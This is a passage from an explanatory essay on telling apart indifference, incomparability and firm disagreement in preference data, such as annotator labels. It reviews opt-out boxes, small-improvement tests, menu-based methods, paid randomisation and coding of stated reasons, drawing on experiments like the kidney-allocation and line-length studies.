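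These figures assume that there are only two types. A staff with fixed opinions on all three questions could have produced the same forms: 675 people would lean the same way throughout, 225 would depart from their usual side only on the swimming-or-climbing question, 75 only on the day out and 25 only on the trip. τ would then be 1 for every question. If the company allows for three types, with firm supporters of each trip and a group of undecided people, the condition requires at least eight options across the three questions, but three two-option questions have only six.

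### Faults in linked data

Annotators often judge too few of the same items. If 1,000 annotators each judge 10 questions drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, the expected number who answer both questions in any given pair is only 0.09. The developer can avoid this by giving everyone a small common set of questions. Even then, if 25 people answer two evenly split questions and their answers are unrelated, the covariance will typically differ from zero by about 0.2 by chance.

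Describing an individual takes even more answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons determine one person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Their calculation also starts from the probability that the person chooses each option, which we can't learn from a single answer to each question.

Stable differences in how people read the instructions are harder to spot because they raise the covariances just as differences in taste do. If an instruction asks for the "better" response, some annotators may look for accuracy and others for politeness. Saravanan and colleagues cite earlier work that traced disagreement in preference data to unclear tasks and styles of responding. To check for different readings, the developer can give a random half of the annotators a clearer instruction. If answers to different questions are much less correlated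 in that half, different readings probably caused part of the apparent disagreement.

Some developers record a country or an age group instead of a code for each person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about annotators can improve a model trained for people with different preferences. But group labels capture only the differences between groups. Suppose the company has two departments of equal size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other firmly prefer the seaside. The department averages are +0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.04. If the company recorded only departments, it would find almost no persistent disagreement, although the true τ is 1.

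Chidambaram and colleagues used countries in this way in another simulation. In one survey, 84% of Mexicans favoured using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. Each simulated Mexican drew an answer at random with those probabilities, so all of them were equally likely to favour it, and each could change answers between draws. The method might recover differences between countries from such data, but it could not find lasting disagreements among Mexicans, because the simulation contained none. In real data, giving each annotator a random code number would preserve such disagreements.

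## Let people answer "equal" or "cannot compare"

Repeats and linked answers can only limit α, because employees with no preference still have to tick a trip. The company can measure α more directly by giving them another box to tick. Suppose it adds two, and the 1,000 forms come back like this:

| Answer | Employees |
|---|---|
| I prefer the seaside | 300 |
| I prefer the mountains | 300 |
| Both trips are equally good for me | 250 |
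| I can't say which is better for me | 150 |

### What the extra boxes reveal

If people use the boxes as intended, α is the share who tick either of the new ones, here 0.4. The lead μ is the share who prefer the seaside minus the share who prefer the mountains, here 0. Saravanan and colleagues split α into two parts:

α = α_tie + α_inc

Here α_tie is the share of responses that express a tie, and α_inc is the share that express incomparability. With separate boxes, the company learns that these are 0.25 and 0.15. With a single box marked "no preference", it would learn only their total, 0.4, and couldn't tell from the forms how to divide it. Some employees may not want to answer, and another box for refusals would keep them out of both shares.

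The extra boxes also remove the problem of undecided people who lean to one side. The company with 500 seaside supporters and 500 undecided employees who otherwise tick last year's destination would no longer get an even split. We would expect 500 ticks for the seaside, none for the mountains and 500 for "no preference".

But adding answer options to the form does not reveal τ. Of 1,000 people, 300 may always prefer the seaside, 300 always the mountains, and 400 always neither, which gives a τ of 0.6. Or all 1,000 may be alike, each preferring the seaside on 30% of days, the mountains on 30% and neither on 40%, which gives a τ of 0. The company needs to ask the same people again to tell these cases apart. If it codes both opt-out answers as 0, the covariance between the two forms again equals τ, provided that each person's answers are independent given her type. Repeating the form also shows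 whether the same people keep opting out, since about 400 would opt out both times in the first case and about 160 in the second.

Measuring α takes fewer people than measuring τ. A bound that Saravanan and colleagues use implies that 1,000 forms will put the estimate of α within about 4 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time. Their guarantee that an analyst draws the right conclusion about both quantities requires 16 times as many repeated pairs as opt-out answers.

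### Wording, consequences and follow-up questions

The label on an opt-out box determines what the box measures. An employee who ticks "flip a coin" accepts a way to settle the matter, one who ticks "equally good" judges the trips, and one who ticks "not now" postpones the choice. Employees with the same preferences may treat these labels differently, so if the company wants to know α_tie and α_inc, it is best to word the boxes as statements about the trips.

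What happens after people opt out also affects who does so. If a coin decides, an indifferent employee loses nothing, but one who can't compare the trips might welcome the coin as a hedge or object to leaving something important to chance. A coin-flip box therefore mixes the two groups in unknown proportions. Charging a small fee to postpone the choice separates them better, at least in theory. An indifferent employee has no reason to pay, since she can tick either trip for free, while one who can't compare them might pay to avoid a choice she could not defend. But the fee will also deter people who are only slightly torn, so the share who pay it may understate α_inc. If people expect to learn more during the delay, some will postpone for that reason alone.

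The company can also ask everyone who opts out which trip they would pick if they had to. This shows which way undecided people lean and makes the new answers comparable with older forced choices. Announcing the follow-up in advance is better, because people then know that opting out won't save them work.

### Kidneys and coin flips

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested a coin-flip button on kidney choices like those in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. In a pilot study, 62 people could choose a patient or flip a coin, while another 60 had to choose one. (An appendix gives slightly smaller groups, but the vote totals match these figures.) Both groups judged the same 15 pairs, and the same patient won each pair in both groups.

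| | Winning patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced choice | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |

Analysts often discard undecided answers or split them equally between the options. Discarding the coin flips here would give the winning patients 89% of the votes, and splitting them would give 77%. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed significantly from the 83% in the forced group. Their test treats all votes as independent although each person cast 15, so it overstates statistical certainty.

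Comparing the two groups suggests how undecided people behave when they have to pick a patient. If the groups were alike and the button changed nothing for people who would not use it, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the winning patient in a forced choice, compared with 50% if undecided people chose at random.

For one pair, 54 of the 60 people in the forced group chose the same patient, a lead of 0.8. If undecided people had tossed fair coins, at most 20% of responses could have lacked a strict preference. Yet 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin for that pair did so. McElfresh and colleagues repeatedly saw this with patients who differed by a single drink. Most people favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but preferred a coin flip when they could have one. Some of them may have had a slight preference that they thought too trivial to decide who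 gets a kidney. If so, they flipped the coin because it seemed fairer, and α is lower than the coin flips suggest.

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues asked why people flip. They gave 40 random pairs each to 132 people who could flip a coin and 132 who had to choose a patient, then dropped 26 people from the first group who never flipped. They assumed that each person scores a patient by a weighted sum of the three features. Each of the three possible answers gets its own score, which determines its probability by the same rule as in the earlier three-response model. The models differ in how they score flipping. In the simplest, the score for choosing a patient is that patient's lead over the other, and the score for flipping is a fixed number, λ. If λ is 1, a person flips 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 27% of the time when one leads by 2. In other models, people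 tend to flip when the patients differ greatly, when both are poor candidates, when both are good ones, or when neither is better on every feature. When the choice is forced, the models assume that a person who would have flipped either picks a patient with a fair coin toss or redraws her answer until it is a patient.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They also fitted pooled models to half the answers from 20 people and, separately, from 100 people, and tested them on the remaining half. In the table, the columns for individuals give the share of people for whom each model came first. The pooled columns cover only the coin group and give the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to people's actual answers, which is converted from the reported fit. Guessing among three answers would score 33%.

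| People flip a coin when… | Individuals, coin available | Individuals, forced choice | 20 people pooled | 100 people pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patients score almost the same | 27% | 20% | 41% | 42% |
| the patients' scores differ greatly | 10% | 23% | 41% | 39% |
| both patients score low | 8% | 1% | 39% | 37% |
| both patients score high | 21% | 1% | 42% | 39% |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0% | 2% | 34% | 35% |
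| *Standard choice model (logit)* | 5% | 3% | 41% | 39% |
| *Random answers* | 1% | 5% | 37% | 34% |
| *Neural network* | 28% | 46% | 21% | 46% |
| *Mixture of two rules* | – | – | 42% | 41% |

No single rule describes everyone. The rule closest to indifference, flipping when the patients are almost the same, did best for only 27% of people in the coin group. Another 21% seemed to flip when both patients scored high. For the pooled group, the best model depended on the amount of data. With 20 people, a mixture of two rules tied for first with the "both score high" rule. With 100, the neural network did best, followed by the "almost the same" rule, but a network does not show why people flip.

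The individual results are fragile because the leading rules predicted almost equally well and were fitted to only 20 answers per person. In the forced group, the rules for very similar and very different patients had the same typical score on the test answers. This is expected, because the two rules differ mainly in when they predict that people would flip a coin, and this group did not have that option.

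The "neither patient is better on every feature" rule is the closest to incomparability, and it fitted worst. But it is a crude version of the idea. Someone comparing a much younger patient with one who drinks slightly less may not feel torn, yet under the rule she would still flip a coin. The rule's poor fit is therefore weak evidence about people who feel torn only when the reasons on each side are strong.

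### Choosing several options, or none

Economists have tried to separate ties from incomparability without asking people to report either. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* begins with an example of why ties matter. One resident prefers planting trees to building a playground, and two others find the projects equally good. If each must vote for just one project, the playground can win by two votes to one although nobody prefers it. If they can vote for both, the trees win by three votes to two.

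The experiment offered 273 people 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards. Everyone could select several options from a menu. One group had to select at least one, while the other could also postpone the choice for a small fee, without learning anything new in the meantime. The analysis compared each person's selections with three rules:

- A person with a complete ranking selects every option that is at least as good as all the others.
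- A person with an incomplete ranking selects every option that no other option beats.
- A person with an incomplete ranking selects the options that are at least as good as all the others, and postpones if there are none.

Under the last rule, people who find two options equally good select both, and people who cannot compare them postpone. These actions give the analyst the same information as the two boxes on the company's form. Under the middle rule, people select both options in either case, so the analyst has to look at how each option compares with a third to tell the cases apart.

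A rule counted as a good description if a person's selections were within 10% of fitting it perfectly. A complete ranking best described 34% of subjects and an incomplete one 22%, while none of the three rules described the other 44% well. Nearly 80% of the well-described subjects (about 45% of all subjects) had at least one tie, and the rest (about 11% of all subjects) had none. Among those with incomplete rankings, almost two-thirds had both ties and pairs they could not compare, and the analysis could separate the two.

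The paper calls this the first empirical separation of the two. The result is good evidence that one person can have both kinds of response, but the shares depend on the 10% cut-off and the three rules. Another 10% of subjects seemed either to settle for anything good enough or to want a random choice, so they may have selected both gift cards without considering them equally good.

*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024), an earlier account of the repeated lottery choices, describes an opt-out button labelled "I'm not choosing now". If the computer drew a postponed question for payment, the subject had to choose then and pay 0.5 pounds or euros. People rarely postponed, and did so mainly on hard menus. One such menu paired two lotteries that each had an average prize of 12 and a one-in-four chance of paying nothing. Otherwise, one paid 10 or 20 and the other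 paid 9 or 24.

Subjects rarely postponed, but this doesn't show that they usually had a preference, because those who appeared indifferent between lotteries had no reason to pay a fee. Some subjects may also have postponed even though they could compare the lotteries. Only one of the 75 questions counted, so postponing cost less than a penny on average and usually spared them the decision altogether.

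### Lines of known length

In studies of trips and patients, nobody knows the right answers, so people's use of the button can't be checked against them. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, avoided this problem by asking 113 people to pick the longer of two lines. The subjects saw one line at a time and earned more for a longer line, up to $10. One line was always longer, by between 1 and 30 pixels, and the subjects knew this. Each of the 12 pairs appeared five times as a forced choice and five times with a button that left the choice to a computer's coin flip.

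When the lines differed by 1 pixel, worth 33 cents, people picked the longer line in 49.7% of forced choices, no better than chance. Yet they pressed the button for this pair only 19% of the time, and only one person pressed it on all five occasions. When the lines differed by 30 pixels, people still pressed it 2% of the time, although they almost never picked the wrong line when they had to choose.

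The opt-out share can therefore be low even when the answers carry almost no information. Many subjects probably believed they saw a difference. Such a person has a strict preference at that moment, and her errors count as noise, not as part of α. The company could likewise misread a small α as a sign of firm preferences.

The line data also allow a check on the fair-coin assumption. Over all pairs, when the button was available, subjects picked the longer line in 69.4% of rounds and pressed the button in 12.4%. Splitting the presses equally between the two lines gives 75.6%, very close to the 76.2% in forced choices. A fair coin is a good description of what undecided people do when forced to choose between lines, but a poor one for kidneys, so an analyst can't apply the assumption to a new kind of choice without testing it.

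### Checking why people opt out

Some people opt out to save effort. The easy question about the free breakfast would reveal some of them, since an attentive employee has no reason to opt out of it. The company can also tell a random half of the staff that if they opt out, they will have to choose afterwards. If fewer people opt out in that half, some people in the other half were probably opting out to avoid work. A rise in opt-outs towards the end of a long form would suggest tiredness. Duffy and Smith found no such rise over 120 rounds.

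Others have a preference but don't want to be responsible for the outcome. McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god". To find them, an analyst can make those who opted out choose on two occasions some weeks apart. If most of them pick the same patient both times, they probably had a preference, although some may only be repeating their first answer. The analyst can also ask a separate group which patient has the stronger claim, without asking them to allocate the kidney. People who fear responsibility should opt out less often in this group.

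If both options are bad, people may opt out to reject them both. Separate ratings of each option would reveal this, because opt-outs would be most common where both ratings are low. A "neither" box would let these people answer more accurately. The kidney results suggest also checking pairs where both ratings are high.

Attitudes to the opt-out can also affect how often people use it. In the line experiment, people who avoided risk in a separate task pressed the button more often, as did people who thought the coin favoured others. If the company sees similar links on its form, it should replace the coin with a plain statement of preference.

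Other people never opt out, including 26 of the 132 offered a coin in the larger kidney study and 21 of the 113 in the line experiment. To check whether such employees simply have firm preferences, the company can list the same trip twice under different letters. Anyone who still claims to prefer one of the listings is unlikely to use the "equally good" box elsewhere. If a fifth of the staff never used the extra boxes but otherwise resembled their colleagues, the true α would be 0.5, not 0.4.

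The new boxes may also change the answers of people who don't use them. To test this, the company can give a random half of the staff the old form. If the boxes only take ticks from people who would otherwise have been forced to choose, then

share for A with the boxes ≤ forced share for A ≤ share for A with the boxes + share who opt out

A forced share clearly outside this range would show that the boxes had altered other answers too. All 15 kidney pairs in the pilot study pass this test, once we correct an apparent misprint in the coin flips for the first pair. All 12 pairs of lines also pass. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

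In the gift-card experiment, people who could postpone made more consistent choices than people who could not. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had earlier found the same difference when people could select only one option. They also found that, for people who could postpone, an incomplete ranking explained choices and postponements better than a complete one. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare may therefore create some of the inconsistency that analysts treat as noise.

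Finally, employees may confuse the two boxes. "I can't say which is better" might sound like a modest way of saying the trips are equal, and someone who feels torn might tick "equally good" because neither trip seems better. Listing the same trip twice reveals part of this confusion, since nobody should find a trip incomparable with itself, but it doesn't identify people who call every hard choice a tie. To find them, the company has to check whether adding a free breakfast to one trip changes their answer.

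## Improve one option slightly

On the form with extra boxes, 250 of the 1,000 employees said the two trips were equally good for them. To find out how many meant it, the company can send these 250 a second form with the same four answers, but with a free breakfast added to the seaside trip. Anyone who found the trips exactly equal should now prefer the seaside. If 200 choose the seaside and 50 tick an extra box again, those 50 were probably not indifferent, provided they care about breakfast.

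### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) traces it to *The Good and the True* (de Sousa, 1974), which framed it in terms of preference and indifference. Joseph Raz later applied it to judgments of value. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the two careers are not equally good either.

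In Chang's general form, A+ stands for a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A would also have to be better than B if A and B were equally good.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, but Chang argues that they can still be comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and that they were not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor whom Chang calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair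 incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, and the two must be on a par. Boot rejects this argument and sides with Raz. The company's test works the same way on either view.

### From the argument to choice frequencies

The company can also run the test with anonymous forced choices. Indifferent employees should respond differently from firmly divided ones when one trip is improved, whereas more answers to the original question would not help tell them apart.

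Suppose we can measure how much people value the trips in common units. Let d be a person's value for the seaside minus her value for the mountains, and let δ be the value of the improvement. Without noise, she chooses the improved seaside trip if d + δ is above 0. With logistic noise of scale s, she chooses it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + δ)/s)

For a person with no preference (d = 0), an improvement of 1 unit and noise of scale 1, this gives about 73%. The table shows the expected share of choices for the seaside in five companies as the improvement grows:

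| The staff | No improvement | 0.1 units | 1 unit | 5 units | 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent, no noise | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone indifferent, noise of scale 1 | 50% | 52% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Firm split, preferences of 10 units | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone torn between two rankings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Firm split, preferences of 0.5 units | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

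In the fourth company, each employee ranks the trips by rest half the time and by adventure the other half. The seaside is 10 units ahead in one ranking and 10 behind in the other.

Improving one option by 1 unit separates the companies with indifferent employees from those with a firm split or torn employees. If the share choosing the improved option stays at 50%, the company can rule out widespread indifference. But the rows for the firm split and the torn employees are identical at every size of improvement, so this test can't distinguish disagreement from incomparability. To do that, the company has to ask the same people again, because torn employees would change their answer about half the time, unless they stick to their earlier one.

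The last row shows how the test can mislead. These employees firmly disagree, but their preferences are only half a unit strong, so a free breakfast worth 1 unit outweighs every preference for the mountains. If the company tested only that improvement, it would conclude that nobody minded where they went. Testing an improvement of 0.1 units as well would have corrected the mistake.

Noise makes indifference harder to identify. A staff without noise could have fixed preferences whose strengths follow the same logistic curve. About 23% of these employees would prefer the mountains by less than 1 unit, so an improvement of 1 unit would move the count from 50% to 73%. Employees who are indifferent but careless would produce the same counts at every size of improvement, so anonymous answers can't distinguish them from employees with many different, mostly weak preferences.

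Incomparability doesn't always leave the count at exactly 50% either. The employee with no settled weight w for rest values the seaside at 1 + 4w and the mountains at 5 − 4w. If breakfast adds 1 unit to the seaside's value at every weight, the seaside wins whenever w is above 3/8. She then chooses it 62.5% of the time if she draws all weights from 0 to 1 equally often. Breakfast changes her choice because some of the weights she considers reasonable, those between 3/8 and 1/2, had put the mountains ahead by less than 1 unit.

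### Choosing the improvements

People have to want the improvement. The company can check this by asking some employees to choose between the seaside with breakfast and the seaside without it. If only 70% take the breakfast, a count that stays at 50% in the main question is hard to interpret, because many employees may not value breakfast or may not have read the form. A good starting size is the smallest improvement that about 95% of people choose in this check. A developer comparing two AI responses could correct a spelling mistake in one, and a researcher studying kidney allocation could add a few months to one patient's life expectancy.

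It is best to improve each option in turn. The company gives a random half of the staff a form with breakfast at the seaside, and the other half a form with breakfast in the mountains. Without noise, an indifferent employee chooses the seaside on the first form and would choose the mountains on the second, whatever her habits for breaking ties. Employees with a strict preference either give the same answer on both forms or follow the breakfast too. Therefore

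share who are indifferent ≤ share for the seaside on the first form − share for the seaside on the second

If 54% choose the seaside when it has the breakfast and 46% still choose it when the mountains have the breakfast, at most 8% of the staff are indifferent. With 500 employees in each half, chance can easily shift this difference by 6 percentage points, so a safer limit is about 14%.

Some indifferent people will overlook the breakfast, so the true share of indifferent people could exceed the limit. If a share k takes the breakfast when choosing between two versions of the same trip, the company can correct for this by dividing the difference by 2k − 1. The limit of 8% becomes about 9% if k is 95%, and about 17% if k is 73%. This correction assumes that indifferent people make no more errors between two different trips than between two versions of one trip. If different trips are harder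 to compare, the true share could be higher than the corrected limit.

Larger improvements show how strong the opposing preferences are. Suppose the seaside gets 52% of choices with an improvement of 1 unit, 55% with 5 units and 90% with 12. Then about 35% of the answers came from people who favoured the mountains by between 5 and 12 units when they answered. The company could use vouchers as the improvement because it can vary their value in small steps, although €20 is worth more to some employees than to others. Each group should see only one voucher value, since an employee who sees it rise from form to form may hold out for a bigger one, or switch because she thinks the company wants her to.

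### Uncertainty, vagueness and transitivity

An employee who ignores the breakfast might not know which trip is better for her. Chang calls this a simple but powerful objection to the usual defence of the small-improvement argument, since people can easily misjudge comparisons this hard.

Chang replies with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has both drinks in front of her, and it is hard to see what she could fail to know about her own taste. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the taster's memory of the coffee might fade before she tries the tea, so Chang offers an alternative case of two dresses seen side by side.

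Nobody has such authority over which of two philosophers is more talented. Chang describes an appointments committee that studies all the written work of two candidates, takes advice from around the world and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is more talented. If such judgments are common, a critic who rejects them has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

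She also gives a version that does not depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. Take two very different careers, X and Y, and change the salary of X gradually. With enough money X is better than Y, and with too little it is worse. Suppose a single dollar can never take X from worse than Y to better than Y. Then at some salary X is neither better nor worse. If the careers were equally good at that salary, 50 cents more would make X better and 50 cents less would make it worse. Those two versions of X differ by a dollar, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equally good at that salary either.

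Suppose an employee is uncertain about the seaside trip and thinks it equally likely to turn out 10 units better for her than the other trip or 10 units worse. If she goes by the average, adding a breakfast worth 1 unit to the seaside trip gives it an expected lead of 1 unit, so she should choose it. Uncertainty alone would therefore not make her ignore a small improvement when the trips are otherwise equal on average. The company can also give a random half of the staff more information about both trips. If many more of them than of the other half then tick a preference, lack of information probably explains some of the missing preferences.

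Vagueness is harder to rule out. On this view, which Chang associates with the philosopher John Broome, the careers are a borderline case of "better than", so it is neither true nor false that the improved legal career is better. The salary argument resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else. Chang points out that the salary argument relies on a weaker assumption, which does not imply that no amount of money could make X better. She accepts that vagueness might still explain the argument's appeal, and tries to show separately that the hardest cases are not borderline. If Broome is right, an employee who ignores the breakfast is still not plainly indifferent, but the company can't infer from her answer that the trips are incomparable.

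A further objection is that the argument assumes transitivity, so that someone who prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B must prefer A+ to B. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) shows that we could equally well assume that everyone has a complete ranking and conclude that some preferences are not transitive. The employee who ignores the breakfast must then be indifferent between the seaside and the mountains whether or not the seaside comes with breakfast, although she prefers the seaside with breakfast to the seaside without. The paper concludes that we need other reasons to decide which assumption to give up. Someone might, for instance, notice a breakfast when everything else is the same but disregard it when comparing a beach with a mountain.

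### Adding a third option

Economists have developed a version of the test that needs no units. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, showed that we may be able to tell the two states apart from the options a person is willing to choose on different menus. Take the seaside, the mountains and the mountains with a guide, and suppose that everyone likes having a guide:

| Menu | Finds the seaside and the plain mountain trip equally good | Can't compare the seaside with either mountain trip |
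|---|---|---|
| Seaside, mountains | Either | Either |
| Mountains, mountains with a guide | Guide | Guide |
| Seaside, mountains with a guide | Guide | Either |
| All three | Guide | Seaside or guide |

The employee in the last column breaks a standard rule of economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose two menus both include x and y, and a person would choose x from the first and y from the second. The axiom says she must also be willing to choose x from the second. This employee would choose the plain mountain trip when the seaside is the alternative, and she would choose the seaside from the full menu. Under the axiom, she should also be willing to choose the plain mountain trip from the full menu, but she isn't, because the guided trip is better.

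Eliaz and Ok replaced the axiom with a weaker one. Under it, she must be willing to choose an available option x if, for every option she would choose from the menu, she would also choose x from some menu that includes that option. The plain mountain trip fails this condition because she never chooses it when she can have a guide. Her choices therefore satisfy the weaker axiom, and an incomplete ranking explains them.

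The method needs the third option to tell indifference from incomparability. If the company offered only the seaside and the plain mountain trip, the method would classify everyone without a strict preference as indifferent. Eliaz and Ok also require that two options count as equal whenever they compare in the same way with everything else. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that this condition places no further restriction on a person's choices, so the choices can't test it. An employee might be unable to compare two trips that compare in the same way with all the others, and the method would still classify her as indifferent.

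Ok and Tserenjigmid extended the method to people whose choices vary. They ask only whether a person ever chooses an option from a given menu, not how often. In their example, adapted to the trips, an employee chooses equally often between the seaside and the guided mountain trip, and always takes the guided trip over the plain one. Offered all three, she takes the seaside and the guided trip half the time each. If she always takes the seaside over the plain mountain trip, indifference between the seaside and the guided trip explains all her choices. If she instead takes each of those two half the time, no complete and transitive ranking can explain her choices, because the seaside would have to be equal to both mountain trips even though the guided one is better than the plain one. She probably can't compare the seaside with either mountain trip.

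These choices have to come from one person, because a group can produce the second pattern even if none of its members is undecided. This would happen in a company where half the staff always choose the seaside and the other half always choose the mountains but would rather have a guide.

Rare mistakes can also distort the results, because the method treats an option chosen once in a hundred occasions like one chosen half the time. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues did not always give the same answer even on the easy pairs, so some of them would count as having no strict preference there. A person who picks every option at least occasionally from every menu would be classified as indifferent between all of them. An analyst can ignore choices made less often than some cut-off, such as 5% of the time, but then has to justify the cut-off. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe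 their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They also prove that a standard model of noisy choice, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random error, fits their definition of choices that arise from a lack of strict preference, so choices that meet the definition may come from a person with a complete ranking who makes errors.

### Paying for a coin toss

A small fee might separate incomparability from a split between firm preferences, which a small improvement can't do. Suppose employees can pay to have a coin decide their destination. Someone who firmly prefers the seaside would be paying for a chance of losing it. An indifferent employee has no reason to pay, since she could flip a coin herself, and a careless one has no special reason either. That leaves employees who can't compare the trips and would welcome a hedge. Economists including Jianying Qiu and Qiyan Ong have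 studied payment for randomising in connection with indecisiveness.

Being unable to compare two trips does not by itself give anyone a reason to pay for the toss. The cautious employee, who judges each option by its least favourable weight, would pay almost 2 units for it, because the toss is worth 3 to her and each trip is worth barely more than 1. But her rule gives every option a single number, so she has a complete ranking. If she instead prefers one option to another only when it is better at every weight, the toss beats neither trip, because the seaside is worth more at high weights and the mountains at low ones. She is then undecided, and her preferences give her no reason to pay.

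Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate these two possibilities. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that conflict with a complete ranking that satisfies certainty independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which one a person prefers. Either a complete ranking that breaks this principle or an incomplete ranking could explain such choices, so Cettolin and Riedl designed a second task to tell them apart. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In models of this family, a person considers several sets of probabilities possible and prefers an uncertain option only if it is better under all of them, sometimes with an allowance for less plausible ones. They also report that mistakes, distorted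 probabilities and intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern.

A more recent experiment, reported in Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* (2026), suggests the opposite. Adeney recruited 900 people online and excluded 224, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In the first part, participants chose between pairs of lotteries and could mix them at no cost. Most used a slider to set the chance of receiving each lottery, while one group answered the same question ten times and received a mixture in proportion to their answers. In the second part, participants chose between a mixture they had made and one of the lotteries in it, and could again mix the two.

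Suppose a participant first mixes 70% of lottery A with 30% of lottery B. If she wanted exactly that mixture, she should later give it nearly all the weight when the alternative is A. If she prefers A but chooses noisily, she should put more than half the weight on A. The table shows what percentage of mixtures fitted each explanation. Some fitted both, so the columns add to more than 100%. The last column gives the approximate percentages we would expect if people answered the second part at random.

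| Explanation | Slider | Slider, with a reminder | Ten choices | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the mixture itself | 15% | 24% | 11% | 18% |
| Preferred one lottery but chose noisily | 76% | 76% | 78% | 68% |
| Neither | 20% | 18% | 19% | 25% |

Adeney concludes that noise around an ordinary ranking is the main reason people mix. The evidence against a widespread wish for mixtures is fairly strong, though the effect of the reminder weakens it. When participants knew that one of the lotteries on offer in the second part would be their own earlier choice or the computer's, the share who stuck with their mixture rose above the random level, so some people in the other groups may not have recognised the mixtures they had made. The 76% is weaker evidence for noise than it looks, because random answers would have produced about 68%.

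To measure incomplete preferences, Adeney let participants skip a question and receive a random mixture. They skipped 9% of the questions in the first part with the slider and 13% with ten choices. Someone who can't compare two lotteries should also struggle to compare one of them with a mixture of both, so Adeney expected people who skipped the first question to skip the related one too. With the slider, they skipped it only 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had answered the first question.

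Adeney thinks skipping probably gives a lower bound on incomparability, because people tend to prefer answering a question to skipping it, and some dislike leaving a choice to unknown odds. The noisy category may also include undecided people. An employee who draws a new weight for every choice, but more often draws one that favours the seaside, would lean towards the seaside in both parts and count as a noisy chooser. Because mixing was free, the experiment can't show who would have given something up for it. If a company charges a fee for the coin toss, some people will pay it, but the company will have to ask them whether they were hedging or trying to avoid the decision.

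## Collect reasons and response times

The company can ask an employee why she ignored the free breakfast. If she answers on a computer, the company can also record how long she takes.

### What people would say

Firm opponents should give one-sided reasons, and the reasons should differ between the two camps. Someone who can't compare the trips should have weighty reasons on both sides, while an indifferent person should say that nothing important differs. An employee who ticked the wrong box by mistake may give reasons for the trip she did not tick. The answers in this table are invented:

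| Employee (invented) | What speaks for the seaside? | What speaks for the mountains? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly for the seaside | "I haven't had a proper rest since January." | "Nothing. Hills hurt my knee." |
| Firmly for the mountains | "Nothing, I get bored on beaches." | "I look forward to climbing all year." |
| Unable to compare | "I'm exhausted, and I only sleep well by the sea." | "After my operation I may never climb again." |
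| Indifferent | "The hotel looks fine." | "That hotel looks fine too." |

The form should ask for reasons for each trip separately, in random order, because "Why did you choose the seaside?" invites reasons only for the seaside. It should also ask what each trip offers that the other does not. Otherwise an employee who loves good food might list it as an important reason for both trips, although it gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

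A person may have strong reasons to choose the mountains and still be sure that the seaside is better for her. Strong reasons on both sides therefore do not prove that she can't compare the trips, so the form can ask whether the reasons on one side outweigh those on the other.

### Coding the answers

At least two coders read every answer independently. They rate the reasons for each trip as absent, minor or important, going by how much the employee says they matter to her, and then apply a rule that the company fixed in advance:

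| Reasons for one trip | Reasons for the other | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Important | Absent or minor | One-sided |
| Important | Important | Two-sided |
| Absent or minor | Absent or minor | Nothing important differs |

The coders should not see which box the employee ticked, because a coder who knows that she chose the seaside may read more into her reasons for choosing it. Someone else should first delete remarks that reveal her choice, such as "that's why I picked the beach".

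Coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

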